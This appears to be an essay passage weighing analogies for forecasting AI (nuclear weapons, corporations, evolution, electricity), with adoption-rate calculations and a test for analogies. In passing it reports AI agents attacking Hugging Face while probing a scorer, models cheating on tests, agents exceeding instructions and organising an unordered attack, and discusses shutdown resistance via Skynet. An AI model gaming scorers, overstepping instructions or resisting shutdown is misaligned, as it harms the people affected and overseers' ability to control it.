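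Analogies can affect policy. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" recommended tougher policing more often than people who read about it as a "virus", though most of the second group recommended it too. In copyright cases, artists have called image generators collage tools that store compressed copies of their work, while defenders compare them to an art inspector who only takes measurements. A court that accepts one of these comparisons is much more likely to rule for the side that made it. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) gives the example of describing AI development as a "race", which emphasises speed over safety.

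Maas holds that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is reasonable for metaphors that introduce a subject or help interpret a law. But an analogy used to make a forecast can fail in a stronger sense, because the predicted event may not happen.

### Nuclear weapons

AI and nuclear weapons are alike mainly in their effect on rivals. A state that gets far ahead in a decisive technology frightens other states, which then try to catch up or to stop it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on this mechanism when they argue that the threat of sabotage will deter any state from seeking dominance through AI.

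The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and impossible to copy, while a trained AI model is a file that can be copied. Companies also sell AI to anyone who will pay, but bombs have no everyday commercial use.

If AI were like nuclear weapons, it would spread slowly, governments would own it, and inspectors could track it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, and eight decades later only nine states have nuclear weapons. By contrast, open-weight AI models were about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. Private companies build the leading models, and the Pentagon had to argue with one of them over its terms of use. The prediction about deterrence will be harder to check until some state comes close to dominance.

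The comparison with nuclear weapons works better for the chips that AI runs on than for AI models. Like uranium, chips are physical objects that few countries can produce, so governments can count them and restrict their sale. Maas notes that proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency rely on assumptions from nuclear arms control. One is that inspectors would have something to measure, which is more plausible for a data center than for a model that can be copied as a file.

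### Corporations

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in a BuzzFeed essay that the superintelligence feared by technology billionaires looks a lot like capitalism. A company that pursues profit regardless of the harm resembles an AI that pursues paperclips in the same way. Chiang concluded that the billionaires had unconsciously created "a devil in their own image".

Scott Alexander's reply in Slate Star Codex, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepts the resemblance and uses Facebook to illustrate the mechanism behind it. Everyone who works there knows that people value friendships away from the screen, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. An AI could likewise understand what people value without giving it any weight.

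Alexander objects to using the resemblance as a reason to dismiss AI risk. He points out that stars resemble fusion power plants, but this does not show that people will never build such a plant. He also disputes the claim that the fear came from Silicon Valley, since Bostrom at Oxford and Yudkowsky had developed it earlier. Some of his readers thought he had missed Chiang's point, which was to criticise capitalism, not to forecast AI. One added that profit-seeking companies are the most likely builders of dangerous AI, so the two problems are connected.

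The novelist Charles Stross calls corporations "slow AI" and uses their history to predict how computer-based AI will develop. The analogy predicts that AI systems will pursue whatever their score measures and neglect what it leaves out, often without breaking any explicit rule. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did break rules, but METR found that they were mainly trying to understand the scorer, which fits the prediction well.

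The main difference is that a corporation consists of people, who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or resign, and who work at human speed. A regulator often has years to respond to a harmful business practice, but OpenAI's agents had a new message board running within a day of the tests resuming. The comparison is therefore more useful for predicting the kind of harm than how long people will have to stop it. Barnett and colleagues overlook the difference in speed when they compare AI to Microsoft.

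### A new species, or evolution

People use biology for two arguments about AI, one of which compares AI to a new species. Humans took over the habitats of other animals because humans were more capable, usually without hating the animals.

The analogy between AI and a rival species assumes that AI systems will compete with people for resources. Animals compete because their ancestors survived and reproduced by doing so. AI models exist because people train them and pay to run them, and developers discard models that customers dislike. This process is closer to breeding dogs than to the arrival of a rival species. It could still produce unsafe models, because developers select models that seem useful, and a model could seem useful without being safe. So far, however, no AI system has sustained itself outside human control for long enough to compete with people for resources.

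The other argument compares training to natural selection, since a process that selects for results may produce something that pursues other ends. Evolution favoured whatever led to more descendants, but people use contraception. They have desires that once led to children, but no general desire to have as many children as possible. One of Alexander's readers suggests that an AI could be just as indifferent to what its makers intended.

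This analogy predicts that trained systems will sometimes pursue goals that their developers did not choose. By late 2026 there was good evidence for a modest version of that claim, because models had learned to cheat on tests and agents had exceeded their instructions. The evidence that these systems had lasting goals of their own was much weaker.

Unlike evolution, developers can inspect their results and plan ahead. They can test a model, change its training data and try again. Tice and colleagues greatly reduced misaligned answers by adding documents about well-behaved AI. The comparison with evolution gives no reason to expect that such a simple remedy might help, but it is still a useful warning about what happens if developers rely on results alone.

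### Electricity and "normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. They consider AI important, but call it "normal" because they expect people to remain in control of it and its effects to depend on how quickly organisations learn to use it.

The electrification of factories is one precedent for the adoption of AI. When owners first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, they often kept the old building, shafts and belts, and gained little. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. This took a generation, because it required new buildings, new skills and new ways of managing people. If companies also have to reorganise before they benefit much from AI, better models will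 not by themselves speed up the economy.

AI differs from electricity in two important ways. Electricity needed wires and power stations, while AI reaches people through computers and phones they already own. Electric motors also did little to help people design better motors, whereas Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code by May 2026. At least one kind of company has therefore reorganised its work much faster than the factories did.

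Narayanan and Kapoor also expected caution to slow the use of AI where mistakes are dangerous. The chatbot error that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship suggests that this caution is not reliable. The analogy with electricity also gives no reason to expect events such as hundreds of agents organising an attack that nobody ordered. It is mainly a guide to how quickly organisations will adopt AI, and it can be tested against adoption figures.

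### How fast AI is spreading

In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. To compare this with other technologies, it helps to use the odds, which are the share of firms using AI divided by the share not using it:

odds = p / (1 − p)

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few people remain to adopt them. On the simplest such curve, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows by the same factor every month.

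Electric motors supplied about 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories around 1900 and roughly half by 1920. The ratio of electric to other power therefore rose from 1 to 19 to 1 to 1, a 19-fold increase in 240 months. At a constant rate, it would grow by a factor of 19^(8/240), or 1.10, in eight months. If AI had spread at this pace, its share would have risen from 18% to 19.5% over eight months.

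OpenAI reported that ChatGPT, an example of consumer software, had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, an eightfold increase in 23 months. As long as users are a small share of the world's population, the odds that a person is a user grow almost as fast as the number of users. If the odds for firms had grown at the same rate, they would have risen by a factor of 8^(8/23), or 2.06, over eight months, and the share of firms would have risen from 18% to 31%.

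The table also shows when half of American firms would use AI if each pace continued from July 2026.

| Pace | Share of firms in July 2026 | Half of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in factories | 19.5% | Early 2035 |
| Census figures | 22% (actual) | Late 2029 |
| ChatGPT's weekly users | 31% | September 2027 |

The actual figure lies between the two predictions, closer to the one based on electricity. By this measure, AI was spreading among firms about two and a half times as fast as electric motors had in factories, but much more slowly than ChatGPT had among individuals. That makes sense if reorganising work is the main obstacle, since a person can start using a chatbot without consulting anyone.

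The comparison is rough. The electricity figures measure how much of the work motors did, while a firm counts as using AI even if it uses very little. A measure of how much work AI does might put it further behind, but employees may also use chatbots without their employer's knowledge. The result also depends on the starting point. The first power stations opened in the early 1880s, and electricity took almost two decades to supply 5% of factory power. Three years after ChatGPT's launch, 18% of firms were using AI. AI therefore looks much faster than electricity when counted from the invention, though the difference is smaller over the latest eight months alone.

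None of this shows how capable AI will become. A company could develop a dangerous system while most other firms still used AI only to draft emails.

### A test for any analogy

Four questions make it easier to tell whether an analogy, fictional or historical, supports a forecast:

1. What mechanism produced the outcome in the familiar case, and does AI share it?
2. Which differences could stop the mechanism from working?
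3. Which other analogy fits about as well but predicts something else?
4. What observation would count against the analogy?

The table applies them to Skynet and to electric motors.

| | Skynet | Electric motors in factories |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | A system resists shutdown because shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal | Firms gain little from a new technology until they reorganise their work |
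| Main difference | Skynet controls nuclear weapons from the start | AI runs on equipment firms already own and can help to improve itself |
| Rival analogy | Wiener's war machine, which wins by the rules of a badly scored game | Consumer software such as ChatGPT |
| Observation against it | Capable agents accept shutdown even when resisting would help them finish a task and would probably work | More than half of firms use AI by the end of 2027 |

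The rival analogy is the easiest part to skip, and the officials who relied on Milford Haven skipped it. It is also the part with some experimental support. In Green and Armstrong's study, experts who thought of at least two analogies were right more often than those who thought of one. Forecasters need to answer the last question before the evidence arrives. Otherwise, someone who compares AI to Skynet can treat an agent's obedience as a trick, and someone who compares it to electricity can describe any speed of adoption as normal.
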